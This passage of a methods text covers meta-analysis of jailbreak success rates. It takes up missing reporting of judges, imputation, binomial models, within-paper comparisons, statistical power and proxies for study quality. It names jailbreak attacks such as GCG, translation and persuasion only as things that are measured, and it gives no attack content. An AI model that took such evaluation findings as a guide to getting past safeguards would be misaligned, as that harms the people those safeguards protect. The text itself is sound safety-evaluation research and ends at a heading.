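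The audit's main findings include just one figure for safety benchmarks. Only 0.8% of results on them came solely from the model's developer, compared with 15.1% for benchmarks of AI agents and 12.5% for general benchmarks. This figure is less reassuring for jailbreak research because the audit counts anyone other than the model's developer as an outside party, including a team that tests its own new attack on another company's model and would like the attack to look strong. The main findings also don't include how often safety results lack their settings, so a meta-analyst has to count the unknown entries on the coding sheet.

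### Items that only some studies report

If some studies report an item and others do not, the analyst has a missing-data problem. Statistical methods can estimate how the item relates to the results in the studies that report it, and use that relationship to account for the missing values. If no study reports the item, the relationship can't be estimated this way, and only a proxy or a new measurement can help. Within one meta-analysis, some studies might omit the type of judge, while all of them omit the judge's accuracy on the study's own responses.

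The same applies within groups of studies. If only papers on hand-written attacks name their judges, the data contain no direct information about the judges in papers on automated attacks. Any method that fills those gaps must assume the two groups are alike.

The simplest method is complete-case analysis, which drops every study that is missing even one item in the model. It can discard most of the data. If each of the eight items on the sheet were known for 80% of studies, and the gaps were unrelated to one another, only 17% of studies would have all eight.

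Dropping studies can also bias the results, and Schauer, Lee and colleagues (2022) worked out when it does in *On the bias of complete‐ and shifting‐case meta‐regressions with missing covariates*. Complete-case estimates of the coefficients are unbiased if, among studies with the same moderators and the same sampling variance, the chance that a study reports everything does not depend on its result. That chance can depend on the missing item itself without causing bias. For example, suppose careful researchers use better judges and are also more likely to describe them. If judge quality is in the regression, dropping the papers that omit it does not bias the coefficients.

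When the condition fails, the average for a group of studies shifts by approximately

bias ≈ H × (τ² + v) × ψ

Here H is the probability that a study in the group has a missing item, τ² is the unexplained between-study variance as before, and v is the sampling variance. The last term, ψ, is the change in the log-odds of full reporting for each one-unit rise in the study's result. It is negative if studies with higher success rates tend to disclose less. The bias in a difference between two groups is the difference between their biases.

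Suppose 60% of papers on automated attacks and 30% of papers on hand-written ones do not describe their judge. Let τ² + v be 1.5 in both groups and ψ be −0.5, so each one-unit rise in the log-odds of success cuts the odds of disclosure by about 40%. Dropping the incomplete papers lowers the average for automated attacks by 0.6 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the average for hand-written attacks by 0.225. A true difference of 0.5 in favour of automated attacks would appear as 0.275.

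In the scenarios that Schauer and colleagues examined, which used values typical of social and medical research, the bias could be as large as 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations. By a standard conversion, this is about 0.7 to 1.5 in log-odds, enough to make a true rate of 50% appear as 67% to 81%. The bias grows with τ², so it could be larger for jailbreaks, whose success rates vary widely even between similar studies.

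### Whether disclosure depends on results

Jailbreak researchers choose what to disclose in their papers, usually after seeing the results. Some reasons for omitting a detail have little to do with the success rate, such as a page limit or a custom of not reporting temperature. General carelessness also doesn't bias a complete-case analysis if it affects results only through variables included in the regression.

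Other reasons do violate the condition. A team that gets a very high rate using a list of refusal phrases may prefer not to draw attention to the list. Another team with a surprisingly high rate may expect reviewers to doubt it, check a sample by hand, and report the judge's accuracy in full. These two responses would bias the estimates in opposite directions, so even the sign of ψ is uncertain. Schauer and colleagues cite earlier research on other meta-analyses, where missing items were sometimes strongly related to the results and sometimes not.

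Comparing the success rates of papers that describe their judge with those that do not cannot establish whether complete-case analysis is biased. If careful researchers disclose more and also measure lower rates, the two groups will differ even if complete-case analysis is unbiased. A difference is a reason to investigate, for example by asking the researchers who did not describe their judge what judge they used.

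A common way to keep more studies is to fit several smaller regressions, each on one or two of the items, using the studies that report them. Schauer and colleagues advise against this because each regression then omits variables that the others include. Their example has 74 estimates of the effects of treatment for adolescent substance abuse. Each estimate compared two groups of patients, but only 37 reported treatment intensity for both. A regression on these complete cases gave a coefficient of −0.21 for intensive treatment in the second group. A separate regression left out the first group's intensity and used all 41 estimates that reported the second group's. The coefficient changed sign, to 0.16, although neither coefficient differed clearly from zero.

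### The "unclear" category

An analyst can keep incomplete studies by making "unclear" a category of its own. A regression might then have three groups: studies with a sound judge, studies with an unsound judge, and studies where the judge's soundness is unclear. Reviewers of medical trials often use a similar category when a report gives too little detail to assess the risk of bias.

This keeps every study but does not adjust for quality within the unclear group, which mixes sound and unsound judges. In the earlier invented example, the true difference between automated and hand-written attacks was 0.5, and a regression that ignored quality estimated 1.1. If the unclear studies have the same imbalance in quality, comparisons among them will still give 1.1, while comparisons within the other two groups give 0.5. The regression averages these, so if the unclear studies supply half the information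 about the difference, the estimate will be 0.8.

The coefficient for the unclear category is also hard to interpret because it depends on the mix of judges in that group, and it would change if a few more papers disclosed their judges. More elaborate models give each unclear study a probability of belonging to each known category, which requires assumptions about those probabilities.

### Multiple imputation

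Multiple imputation fills each gap with several plausible values and carries the uncertainty through to the final estimate. It has four steps:

1. Build a model that predicts the missing item from everything else on record, including the study's result.
2. Draw a value for each gap at random from the model's predictions, and repeat this to make several complete data sets. If the model gives a paper a 70% chance of having used a language-model judge, the paper gets that judge in about 70% of the data sets.
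3. Fit the meta-regression to each data set.
4. Average the coefficients, and combine their variances so that the final interval reflects both ordinary uncertainty and uncertainty about the missing values.

For m data sets, the combined variance of a coefficient is

W + (1 + 1/m) × B

where W is the average of the variances from the separate regressions and B is the variance of the coefficient between data sets. If the other columns predict the missing item poorly, the imputed values will vary a lot, B will be large, and the interval will be wide.

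Standard multiple imputation assumes that, among studies with the same recorded data, those that report an item do not differ systematically in that item from those that omit it. Complete-case analysis requires a different condition. Imputation can handle disclosure that depends on a study's result, which is recorded for every study, but not disclosure that depends on the unrecorded quality of the judge.

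| Why authors omit the quality of their judge | Complete-case analysis | Standard multiple imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons unrelated to quality or results | Unbiased | Unbiased |
| Authors with poor judges say less about them | Unbiased | Usually biased |
| Authors with high success rates say less | Usually biased | Unbiased |
| Both poor judges and high rates lead to silence | Usually biased | Usually biased |

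The table assumes that the regression and the imputation model are both correct. This is a strong assumption for the imputation model, because a meta-analysis may have only a few dozen studies from which to estimate how a study's judge relates to the other variables. Schauer and colleagues describe the best way to build imputation models for meta-regression as an open question.

In jailbreak research, disclosure probably depends on quality at least as much as on results, which favours complete-case analysis when enough complete studies remain. Running both methods is still worthwhile because if they disagree, at least one of their assumptions is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence because both methods can be biased in the same direction, as in the last row of the table.

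### Extracting details with a language model

Language models can now do much of the work of filling in a coding sheet. Park, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Help Uncover Insights about LLMs?*, used GPT-4o to build LLMEvalDB, a database of 18,127 results from 1,737 papers. Their software found tables with results for four well-known models, extracted each result, and searched the rest of the paper for details of the prompting. The process took a day and cost less than $500. The researchers estimated that experts would have needed about 350 hours to extract the same tables by hand.

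Two doctoral students checked 40 of the records against the papers. All the model names and metrics were correct, as were 98.8% of the numerical results. Accuracy was lowest for the prompting method, at 86.3%, though with only 40 records checked, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 94%.

Prompting method is the field most like the items on a safety coding sheet, because authors describe it in varied language and often away from the results table. LLMEvalDB has no fields for the judge, the number of attempts or the decoding settings, so its error rates for those are unknown. Park and colleagues also found that many extracted descriptions were too vague to use. A label such as "LLM judge" would have the same problem, since it omits the model, the instructions and the passing score.

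Even random errors of this size can shrink the estimated difference between groups of studies. Suppose software sorts studies into two equal groups by type of attack, is right 86.3% of the time, and errs equally often in each direction. The estimated difference between the groups will be 27% too small.

Newer models make fewer mistakes on related tasks. *ARA* (2026) describes a system in which language models read papers to assess whether others could reproduce them. The system's rate of "consistency failures" was 19% to 41% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, depending on the temperature, and 1% to 6% with a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. These tests used only ten papers, and consistent answers can still be wrong.

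For a missing-data analysis, the worst extraction error is entering a plausible guess as a reported fact, because it hides that the information is missing. In LLMEvalDB, 30% of records don't give a prompting method and 50% don't give the number of worked examples in the prompt. The human check suggests that the papers did omit these details. Park and colleagues think the studies probably used a default setup, but a coding sheet should still record the details as unknown. Analysts can catch many false entries by requiring the software to quote the passage that supports each one. They should also check a random sample by hand and publish the error rate for every field.

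### A shared format for results

Extraction would matter less if researchers published their results in a standard form. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared format and a public repository that held more than 200,000 results in May 2026. Each record lists the settings and states who ran the test, which model they tested, how they accessed it, and what the score means. If a setting is unknown, the record marks it as missing rather than giving a default value.

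The developers wrote software that converts the logs of three common testing programs into this format. For Inspect AI, one of the three, the software also records the judge model and its instructions when the logs contain them. A jailbreak study with complete records would therefore have most of the coding sheet filled in.

An optional second file holds the individual prompts, responses and scores, which could help a meta-analyst even more. The analyst could score every study's responses with the same judge and, if there are several scored responses per request, convert results to a common number of attempts. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that publishing such data should be standard practice and introduces an archive of 10 million responses to 155,000 test items.

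Individual responses can also reveal faults that don't show in an average score. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared the results with the official records. On one benchmark, the official responses from the model Pythia were empty and had scored zero, while the rerun produced text and some correct answers. In a jailbreak study, the same fault could raise the score, because keyword matching would count an empty response as a successful jailbreak.

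The format accepts partial records and does not make anyone disclose more. Its developers expect some companies to keep leaving out settings. Averaged across the repository's 31 source formats, only 23% of records included the temperature and 30% the sample size. These figures overlap with those of the *Evaluation Cards* audit because the audit took its data on test runs from the same repository.

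Jailbreak researchers also have a reason to withhold some data, since a successful response may contain dangerous instructions. They could publish each response's score without its text. Others could then calculate the success rate for a different number of attempts, but they couldn't rescore the responses with a different judge.

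## Fitting the model and using comparisons within papers

After filling in the coding sheet, the analyst chooses a scale for the success rates, a weight for each result and a way to handle results from the same paper. When study quality is unreported, the most important decision is whether to compare attacks across papers or only within them.

### Rates of 0% and 100%

Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, and such rates are common in jailbreak research. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, 16 of the 72 combinations of attack, model and judge gave a rate of exactly 0% or 100%.

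When an attack succeeds on every request or on none, its log-odds are infinite. The usual fix is a continuity correction, which adds 0.5 to both the number of successes and the number of failures. An attack that succeeds on 50 requests out of 50 then has log-odds of ln(50.5/0.5) = 4.6, and one that succeeds on 500 out of 500 has 6.9. Neither attack ever failed, so the gap of 2.3 reflects only the number of requests. The correction also gives both results a variance of about 2, although one study is ten times larger. Deeks and colleagues warn that in comparisons of two groups, the correction usually pulls estimates towards no difference and overstates their variance, so the affected studies get too little weight.

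A binomial mixed model avoids the problem by using the counts directly:

s ~ Binomial(n, p), where ln(p/(1 − p)) = β0 + β1x + u

Here s is the number of successes in n requests, p is the study's true success rate, and u has variance τ² as before. Software finds the coefficients that make the observed counts most probable. A result of 50 out of 50 needs no correction, because its probability can be calculated for any true rate. For example, the probability is 60.5% if the true rate is 99% and 7.7% if the true rate is 95%.

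Deeks and colleagues advise against inverse-variance methods for rare events. For risks above about 1%, they list logistic regression, a close relative of the binomial mixed model, among the best performers. Their advice is about medical trials with two groups, but the same difficulty arises when an attack nearly always works, because its failures are rare events. The binomial model is therefore the better default for jailbreak data. However, if every study of one type of attack reports 100% success, no finite coefficient fits best, and the analyst needs a version of the model that limits how large the coefficients can become.

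### Weights and the between-study variance

In a random-effects regression on log-odds, each result has a weight of 1/(v + τ²), where v is its sampling variance and τ² is the residual variance between studies. When τ² is large, the number of requests hardly affects the weight. At a success rate of 90%, v is 0.11 for 100 requests and 0.011 for 1,000. With a τ² of 1.5, the larger study gets 7% more weight, whereas fixed-effect pooling would give it ten times as much.

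Analysts estimate τ² from the scatter that sampling error and the moderators don't explain. The DerSimonian–Laird method has a simple formula, but other methods have performed better in simulations. Cochrane's software now defaults to restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which chooses the τ² that makes the observed scatter most probable, after allowing for the coefficients having been estimated from the same data. According to Deeks and colleagues, the methods can give very different values of τ², but the choice of method seldom changes the pooled estimate much.

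Standard confidence intervals are calculated as if the estimated τ² were exact, which makes them too narrow when there are few studies. The Knapp–Hartung adjustment rescales the variance of each coefficient to match the observed scatter around the fitted line, and replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one from the t-distribution. The multiplier is 2.23 for 12 studies and two coefficients. It is 12.71 for two studies and one coefficient, so the interval for the hypothetical Papers A and B would widen from 9%–97% to practically 0% to practically 100%. The recommendation in Cochrane's software is to use the adjustment when there are at least three studies and the estimated τ² is above zero. If the estimate is zero, the adjusted interval can be too narrow.

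None of this corrects for an inaccurate judge, because v measures only sampling error. Suppose the true success rate is 5%. One study scores 10,000 requests with the judge from an earlier example, which recognises 90% of real successes but also counts 20% of failures as successes. This study will report about 23.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 22.7% to 24.3%. Another study has experts check 100 responses and reports 5%, with an interval from about 2% to 11%. Fixed-effect pooling gives the larger study almost 380 times as much weight and produces an average of 23.4%. Random-effects pooling with a τ² of 1.5 weights the two almost equally and produces 12%, which is still more than double the true rate.

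### Results that share a paper, a model or a benchmark

A paper that tests eight attacks with one judge contributes eight results, and any fault in the judge can affect all of them. If the results within each paper have a correlation of ρ, the variance of an average over papers with m results each is larger than it would be for independent results by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

For 40 papers with eight results each and a ρ of 0.5, the factor is 4.5. The 320 results then provide as much information about the average as 71 independent ones. An analyst who ignored this would report an interval less than half as wide as it should be.

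Results from different papers are not fully independent. Many teams attack the same few models with the same requests, so an unusually vulnerable model raises the success rates in every paper that tests it.

A multilevel model represents this dependence with extra random terms:

y = β0 + β1x + a + u + e

All results from one paper share the new term, a, which is a departure from the regression line. The analyst can add similar terms for each target model and each benchmark. The regression assumes that these departures are normally distributed, that they are unrelated to the moderators, and that its terms cover every important source of correlation.

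To get cluster-robust standard errors, the analyst fits the regression as usual, then recalculates the standard errors from the combined residuals of each paper. This allows any pattern of correlation within a paper but assumes that separate papers are independent, which is doubtful because papers share models and benchmarks. Clustering by both paper and target model helps if there are enough of each. With fewer than about 40 clusters, the standard errors tend to be too small unless the analyst applies a further correction.

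Modelling only some of the shared features can be a mistake. Habibnia and Gendron (2025), in *Evaluating Meta-Regression Techniques*, compared ten types of model on simulated experiments whose results varied by both place and time. Standard models with one term per study did best. Models with terms for both place and time did almost as well, and models with only one of the two did worst. The same may be true of target models and benchmarks in jailbreak data, although nobody has run the equivalent simulation.

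### The assumption that unreported quality breaks

Cluster-robust errors only change the width of the intervals. Multilevel models also change the weights, and therefore the coefficients. But β1 is unbiased only if a and u are unrelated to the moderators. This assumption matters more here than the choice of scale or the estimate of τ². Habibnia and Gendron write that it rarely holds in practice, and Stanley and Doucouliagos (2013), in *Better than Random*, list it as one of the weaknesses of random-effects meta-regression.

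If the regression leaves out unrecorded quality, the term γq becomes part of a. When quality differs between the types of study, a is then related to x, which violates the assumption. The resulting bias is the γδ derived earlier, and treating the missing term as random does not remove it.

When papers report several results, the bias is usually smaller, because a random-effects model combines differences between papers with differences between attacks in the same paper, and a shared judge's effect cancels out only in the latter. In the earlier invented example, the true difference between automated and hand-written attacks was 0.5, and a regression without quality gave 1.1. If comparisons within papers supply three quarters of the information, the random-effects estimate is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1.1 = 0.65.

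### Unrestricted weighted least squares

Stanley and Doucouliagos, who are economists, also object to the weights in random-effects models. Adding τ² to every variance makes the weights more equal and so gives small studies more influence. If small studies tend to get published only when their results are striking, this increases the bias. Their alternative, unrestricted weighted least squares, multiplies every sampling variance by the same factor, φ:

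| Method | Assumed variance of a result | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Random effects | v + τ² | 1/(v + τ²) |
| Unrestricted weighted least squares | φv | Proportional to 1/v |

Because φ is the same for every study, the coefficients are identical to those of a fixed-effect regression. The confidence intervals are wider by a factor of √φ.

Stanley and Doucouliagos tested both methods on simulated sets of 20 or 80 estimates, in which true results varied as random-effects models assume. When half of the estimates had to be statistically significant to be published, the random-effects method had 61% more bias on average than the other method and more than twice the mean squared error. Without this selection, the two methods performed about equally well.

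In the same simulations, half of the studies left out a relevant variable, and a yes-or-no moderator recorded which ones. Including this moderator in the regression removed almost all the resulting bias. Every study also left out another variable, and Stanley and Doucouliagos point out that their regression could not correct for that. The effect of this second omission averaged zero across studies, so it added scatter but no overall bias. Keyword judges mostly overcount successful jailbreaks, so their errors can't be expected to average out in the same way.

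Defenders of random effects reply that the multiplicative model has little justification. Thompson and Sharp, whom Stanley and Doucouliagos quote, saw no intuitive reason to multiply a study's variance by a constant. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) discusses prediction as one aim of a random-effects model. An analyst can use the model's τ² to estimate the range in which a new study's true result will probably fall, but unrestricted weighted least squares provides no τ². Stanley and Doucouliagos accept that the multiplicative model may be wrong and defend unrestricted weighted least squares on its performance. The published version of their paper, *Neither fixed nor random* (2016), acknowledges that random effects may be slightly preferable if there is no publication bias and the variation between studies is known to be additive.

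Medical data give the newer method some support. Stanley, Ioannidis and colleagues (2023) drew the conclusion in their title, *Unrestricted weighted least squares represent medical research better than random effects*, from 67,308 Cochrane meta-analyses. Xu, Daly and Béliveau (2026), in *Identifying Conditions Favouring Multiplicative Heterogeneity Models in Network Meta-Analysis*, found less decisive evidence in 31 sets of trials, each set comparing several treatments. Seven sets clearly favoured the multiplicative model, three favoured the additive one and 21 favoured neither. The strongest preference for the multiplicative model came from a database error that made the standard errors far too small. After Xu and colleagues corrected it, both models fitted that set about equally well. Standard errors in jailbreak data could also be too small if coders treat repeated responses to one request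 as independent.

Log-odds create a further problem for unrestricted weighted least squares, because their sampling variance, v, depends on the success rate. With 100 requests, v is 0.04 at a rate of 50% and 1.01 at 99%. Weights of 1/v would give the first result 25 times the influence of the second, and the pooled rate would be 54%. A random-effects model with a τ² of 1 would give a pooled rate of 83%. For jailbreaks, a binomial or random-effects model is the safer main analysis. Unrestricted weighted least squares is useful as a check on the influence of small studies, but none of these methods corrects for unreported quality.

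### A separate intercept for each paper

Comparisons within papers can correct for it, at least in part. Instead of treating each paper's departure as random, the analyst gives every paper its own intercept, A:

y = A + β1x + u + e

The intercepts can take any values and be related to x in any way. If all results in a paper share the same quality, γq becomes part of A. Subtracting one result from another in the same paper removes A, and γq with it, so the analyst doesn't need to know what the judge was or whether the authors described it.

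In an invented example with two papers, the true log-odds are 0.5 higher for automated attacks than for hand-written ones. Paper C tests mostly automated attacks and uses a keyword list that adds 1.5 to the log-odds of every result. Paper D tests mostly hand-written attacks and has experts check the responses.

| | Automated attacks | Hand-written attacks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper C (keyword list) | 2.0 (four attacks) | 1.5 (one attack) | 0.5 |
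| Paper D (experts) | 0.5 (one attack) | 0.0 (four attacks) | 0.5 |
| Average of all ten results | 1.7 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

Pooling all ten results nearly triples the true difference, while a regression with paper intercepts recovers it exactly.

Medical meta-analyses usually pool the difference between treatment and control in each trial, not the outcomes of all treated patients. Xu and colleagues note that this preserves the benefit of randomisation within trials. Their method, network meta-analysis, also links treatments that no trial has compared directly. If some papers compare attack A with GCG and others compare attack B with GCG, the difference between the two comparisons estimates the difference between A and B. This estimate is valid only if the papers do not differ in ways that change the gaps between attacks.

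With a separate intercept for each paper, a paper that tests only one type of attack provides no information about β1. If 60 papers meet the inclusion criteria and 25 of them test both types, the estimate depends only on those 25. An analyst can keep the other 35 in the data by using random effects and adding the share of each paper's results that come from automated attacks as a predictor. In a linear model, the coefficient on x then reflects comparisons within papers, much as it does with separate intercepts. The coefficient on the share shows how far comparisons between papers differ from comparisons within papers, and a large value suggests that the random-effects assumption has failed.

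Analysts should try a separate intercept for each paper before any proxy for quality. Venue, citation count and code availability are normally the same for every result in a paper, so the intercepts absorb whatever these proxies could explain, along with any other aspects of quality that the paper's results share.

### What paper intercepts cannot fix

The method cannot estimate the average success rate of attacks, because each paper's intercept combines the true level of success in that paper with the effect of its judge, and the regression cannot separate the two. For the same reason, it cannot estimate the effect of any feature that is constant within every paper, such as the year of publication or, if each paper tests only one model, the model's developer. Estimating these quantities still requires a proxy or a direct measurement of quality.

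Unequal effort within a paper is another source of bias. Authors who propose an attack have reasons to tune it more carefully than competing attacks, or to give it more attempts. One paper compared Generation Exploitation, with 392 responses per request, to GCG, with one. The reported rates of 0.89 and 0.31 are 2.9 apart in log-odds, and a paper intercept would not change that gap.

A moderator that marks the authors' own attacks can help if the data also include enough attacks of each type by other people. If nearly every paper compares its own automated attack with older hand-written ones, the regression can't separate the advantage of automation from the advantage of being the authors' own attack. The best evidence then comes from papers that only test existing attacks.

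Finally, a judge's errors can differ between attacks in the same paper. Let γ1 be the effect of quality q on results for one attack and γ2 its effect for another. Subtracting the two results leaves a bias of (γ1 − γ2)q, which disappears only if the two effects are equal. Nguyen and colleagues show how large this bias can be. Under keyword matching, translation attacks scored 96.0% and persuasion 62.0%, a lead of 2.7 in log-odds for translation. Under the language-model judge, translation scored 2.7% and persuasion 52.7%, a deficit of 3.7. The order reversed on each of the three models, so the result does not depend on a single unusual model.

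The language-model judge may have favoured persuasion, because the same model wrote the persuasive prompts. But if success means useful help, the keyword result for translation is clearly wrong, since most of the responses the researchers read only translated the request.

An analyst can check for this problem by letting the difference between attacks vary with the type of judge. This requires several papers for each type of judge, and the papers have to name their judges. If they don't, paper intercepts give a trustworthy estimate only for attacks whose responses are about equally hard for a typical judge to score. Two attacks that both produce plain English answers suit such a comparison better than translation and persuasion do.

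### How many studies and moderators the data can bear

A regression's power is its chance of detecting a real difference, and researchers usually aim for 80%. In *Risk of bias* (2013), Hempel, Miles and colleagues simulated 1.5 million meta-analyses to measure the power to detect differences between two kinds of trial, such as trials of high and low quality. In one scenario, the difference was 0.2 standard deviations, or about 0.36 in log-odds by the standard conversion, which is enough to raise a success rate from 50% to 59%. The unexplained variance, τ², was equivalent to about 0.33 on the log-odds scale.

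Fifty trials of 50 people each had statistical power of about 45%. Making every trial ten times larger raised power only to about 55%. Keeping the trials at 50 people but increasing their number to 100 raised it to about 75%, and 200 trials raised it to about 95%. In a meta-regression of jailbreaks, running more requests per paper would likewise add little power, because most of the variation is between papers.

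Power also falls when one kind of study is rare. Hempel and colleagues based another scenario on a collection of real trials with a τ² of 0.285, or about 0.94 in log-odds. With 200 trials and the same difference of 0.2, power was 75% when half the trials were of high quality and 32% when a tenth were. They conclude that a non-significant result should not count as evidence that quality has no effect. The same caution applies to a non-significant result for a proxy for quality.

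A rough formula gives the number of papers needed for 80% power, if each paper contributes one result:

number of papers ≈ 7.85 × (τ² + v) / (s(1 − s)d²)

Here d is the true difference in log-odds and s is the share of papers in one of the two groups. For comparisons within papers, the number is about 7.85 × ω²/d², where ω² is the variance of the difference between two results from the same paper.

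The table assumes that τ² + v is 1.5, of which 0.9 is shared by results from the same paper, for example because they use the same judge. The remaining 0.6 is specific to each result, so ω² is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2.

| True difference in log-odds | Equal groups of papers | Groups split 25:75 | Papers that test both types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (from 50% to 62%) | 188 | 251 | 38 |
| 0.75 (from 50% to 68%) | 84 | 112 | 17 |
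| 1.0 (from 50% to 73%) | 47 | 63 | 9 |

The numbers of papers below 20 should be two or three higher, because the t-distribution requires wider intervals for small samples. Much of the advantage of within-paper comparisons comes from the variation that a paper's results share. If a paper's results shared no variation, detecting a difference of 0.5 would take 94 papers instead of 38. Comparing two equal groups of papers would take 188, twice as many, only because each paper would supply one result instead of two.

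These figures are for a single moderator. Cochrane suggests at least ten studies per moderator. *Most published meta-regression analyses based on aggregate data suffer from methodological pitfalls* (Geissbühler, Hincapié and colleagues, 2021) traces this rule to a similar one for other kinds of regression and notes that the true minimum for meta-regression is uncertain. The paper examined 81 medical meta-analyses from 2002 and 2012 that used meta-regression and included a median of 23 studies. Of these meta-analyses, 17% had fewer than five studies per moderator, which risks fitting the model to chance patterns.

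A more common problem, in 65% of the analyses, was the risk of ecological fallacy, which means drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages. For example, jailbreak papers whose benchmarks contain more chemistry requests might report lower success rates. This would not show that models refuse chemistry requests more often, because those papers might also use stricter judges. We would need results for individual requests to know whether models do.

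Another 6% of the analyses regressed a treatment's effect on the outcome risk observed in the same trials. The same chance errors then affect both variables and can create a correlation as strong as −0.71 when no relationship exists. A jailbreak analyst would make the same mistake by regressing an attack's improvement over unmodified requests on the success rate of the unmodified requests.

Testing many moderators also produces false positives. If an analyst tests eight unrelated moderators at the usual 5% level and none has a real effect, there is a 34% chance that at least one will appear significant. Choosing the moderators before looking at the success rates limits this risk.

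A matched group of 20 jailbreak papers can therefore support one or at most two moderators, and will reliably detect only very large differences. Fifty papers might support three or four. A moderator with four categories, such as four types of attack, counts as three because it needs three coefficients. These limits depend on the number of papers rather than the number of results, and comparisons within papers can count only the papers that test both types of attack. Few safety datasets will be large enough to include every item on the coding sheet as a moderator, so analysts should use most of the items to form matched groups and reserve the regression for one or two questions.

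## Choosing and testing a proxy for quality

Comparisons within papers are not enough to estimate the average success rate of attacks, or the difference between two attacks that rarely appear in the same paper. For these estimates, an analyst needs a proxy for quality, and a meta-regression on 20 to 50 papers can include only one or two.

### Four conditions for a useful proxy

In a causal diagram, each variable is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first affects the second. In the diagram for a good proxy, the authors' care has arrows to the quality of their method and to the proxy, and quality has an arrow to the reported success rate. For example, careful authors might both check their judge and release their code, but only checking the judge changes the reported success rate.

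The first condition is that the proxy is associated with quality, either because quality affects it or because the two share a cause. If authors release code only because their funders require it, and this requirement is unrelated to the judge, adding code release to the regression would leave the bias unchanged.

The proxy should also have no link to the result except through quality. Publication year doesn't meet this requirement. It may be related to quality because judges may have improved over time, but later papers also tend to test newer models with different safeguards, which affect the success rate directly. This second link doesn't by itself bias the comparison between attacks, because the regression holds year constant. But the coefficient on year combines the effects of better judges and different models, so the analyst can't use it to predict the success rate that a sound study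 would report.

Third, the result must not cause the proxy. Citation count would fail this condition if high success rates attracted citations.

Finally, the proxy must not duplicate the moderator. Automated attacks are programs, so there is always code to release, whereas a hand-written attack may consist only of a list of prompts. The diagram therefore has an arrow from attack type to code release. If every paper on automated attacks came with code and no other paper did, the two variables would be identical and no regression could separate their effects.

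Partial overlap between the proxy and the moderator makes the moderator's coefficient less precise, multiplying its variance by 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the two. A correlation of 0.7 roughly doubles the variance, so the analyst needs about twice as many papers for the same precision. In their guide *Meta-Analysis of Social Science Research*, Irsova and colleagues (2023) recommend removing or merging variables when this factor exceeds 10 and the method has no other protection against overlap. With two predictors, that means a correlation above about 0.95.

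### What happens if high success rates attract citations

Suppose that citations depend on the success rate and on nothing else related to quality:

p = λy + w

Here p is the proxy (the number of citations, on a suitable scale), y is the log-odds of success, λ is the effect of the result on citations, and w is everything else that affects them. Let B be the difference between two types of attack in a regression without citations. Adding citations changes the estimate to

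B × (1 − r²)

where r is now the correlation between citations and results among papers on the same type of attack. The estimate shrinks because papers with equal citations tend to have similar success rates, whichever attack they test. Holding citations constant therefore removes part of the difference that the analyst wants to measure.

In the earlier invented example, the true difference was 0.5 and a regression without quality gave 1.1. If r is 0.5, adding citations lowers the estimate to 1.1 × 0.75 = 0.825. This removes nearly half of the bias, but the estimate would shrink by the same proportion if both types of attack had equally good studies. The regression without citations would then give the correct answer of 0.5, and adding citations would lower the estimate to 0.375.

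The sign of the proxy's coefficient is a partial check on the proxy. If weak methods inflate success rates, papers that score higher on a good proxy should report lower rates. A positive coefficient on citations would suggest that high reported success rates attract citations, while a negative one would be less informative because both quality and results could affect citation counts.

Venue has the same problem if reviewers prefer papers with high success rates. An analyst can avoid it by using a feature fixed before the experiment, such as the authors' publication record on the day they submitted the paper.

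### The candidates

| Candidate | Why it might track quality | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review and venue | Reviewers may reject papers with poor judges | Reviewers may also favour high success rates |
| Citations | Researchers may build on studies they trust | High success rates may attract citations |
| Author record | Experienced researchers may choose better methods | Well-known teams may have more computing power and run stronger attacks |
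| Institution | Colleagues may catch mistakes | Richer institutions may also run stronger attacks |
| Industry involvement | Companies can pay for expert judges | Companies may test their own models, which have different safeguards |
| Year | Judges may improve over time | Models and attacks also change |
| Sample size | Well-funded teams may afford both a large test and a good judge | Cheap judges make large tests possible, so larger studies may be less accurate |
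| Released and runnable code | Careful authors may be more willing to share | Automated attacks come with code, and authors may withhold code for very effective attacks |
| Completeness of reporting | Authors who chose their judge carefully may describe it | Authors may decide what to disclose after seeing the results |

Author record, institution and industry involvement are fixed before the experiment, so the result can't cause them. Whether they track quality is less certain.

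Sample size is a poor proxy for quality, even though it is nearly always available, because it measures precision, which the regression weights already reflect.

### Prestige as a sign of quality

Venue, citations, author record and institution all measure prestige to some extent. The best evidence on whether prestige tracks quality comes from outside AI.

Dougherty and Horne used software that recalculates the statistical tests in psychology and neuroscience articles. About 12.6% of the articles had at least one error that changed whether a result counted as statistically significant. These articles had 52.1 citations on average, compared with 46.8 for the others. Once the researchers accounted for impact factor, year, number of authors and area of psychology, citations had practically no relation to the error rate.

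Impact factor was a slightly better proxy. Errors fell from about four per 100 tests in the journals with the lowest impact factors to just under two in those with the highest. But the model explained only about 2% of the variation in errors between articles, so knowing an article's journal was almost no help in predicting its accuracy. Statistical errors are also a narrow measure of quality. In 190 attempts to replicate published findings, 80 succeeded, and findings from higher-impact journals were, if anything, less likely to replicate.

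Citation counts also depend on things unrelated to a study's method. Dougherty and Horne list title length, the size of the author's social network, social media use and the topic's popularity.

Venue may be an unreliable proxy for quality in machine learning because acceptance depends partly on luck. Dougherty and Horne describe an experiment at NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences, in which two panels independently reviewed the same submissions. The organisers measured the arbitrariness of the decisions at about 60%, on a scale where perfect consistency would score 0% and random selection would score 78%. So even if reviewers cared only about accuracy, acceptance would be only loosely related to accuracy.

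Some evidence is more favourable to journal rank. *What is the impact of a research publication?* (Fazel and Wolf, 2017) describes an analysis of the United Kingdom's 2014 national research assessment, which compared 15 metrics with expert panels' ratings of almost 150,000 papers. For psychiatry, clinical psychology and neurology, most correlations were weak to moderate, and the strongest was with a measure of journal rank. The panels could presumably see which journal had published each paper, so part of this correlation may reflect the journals' reputations.

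### Prestige and code in AI safety benchmarks

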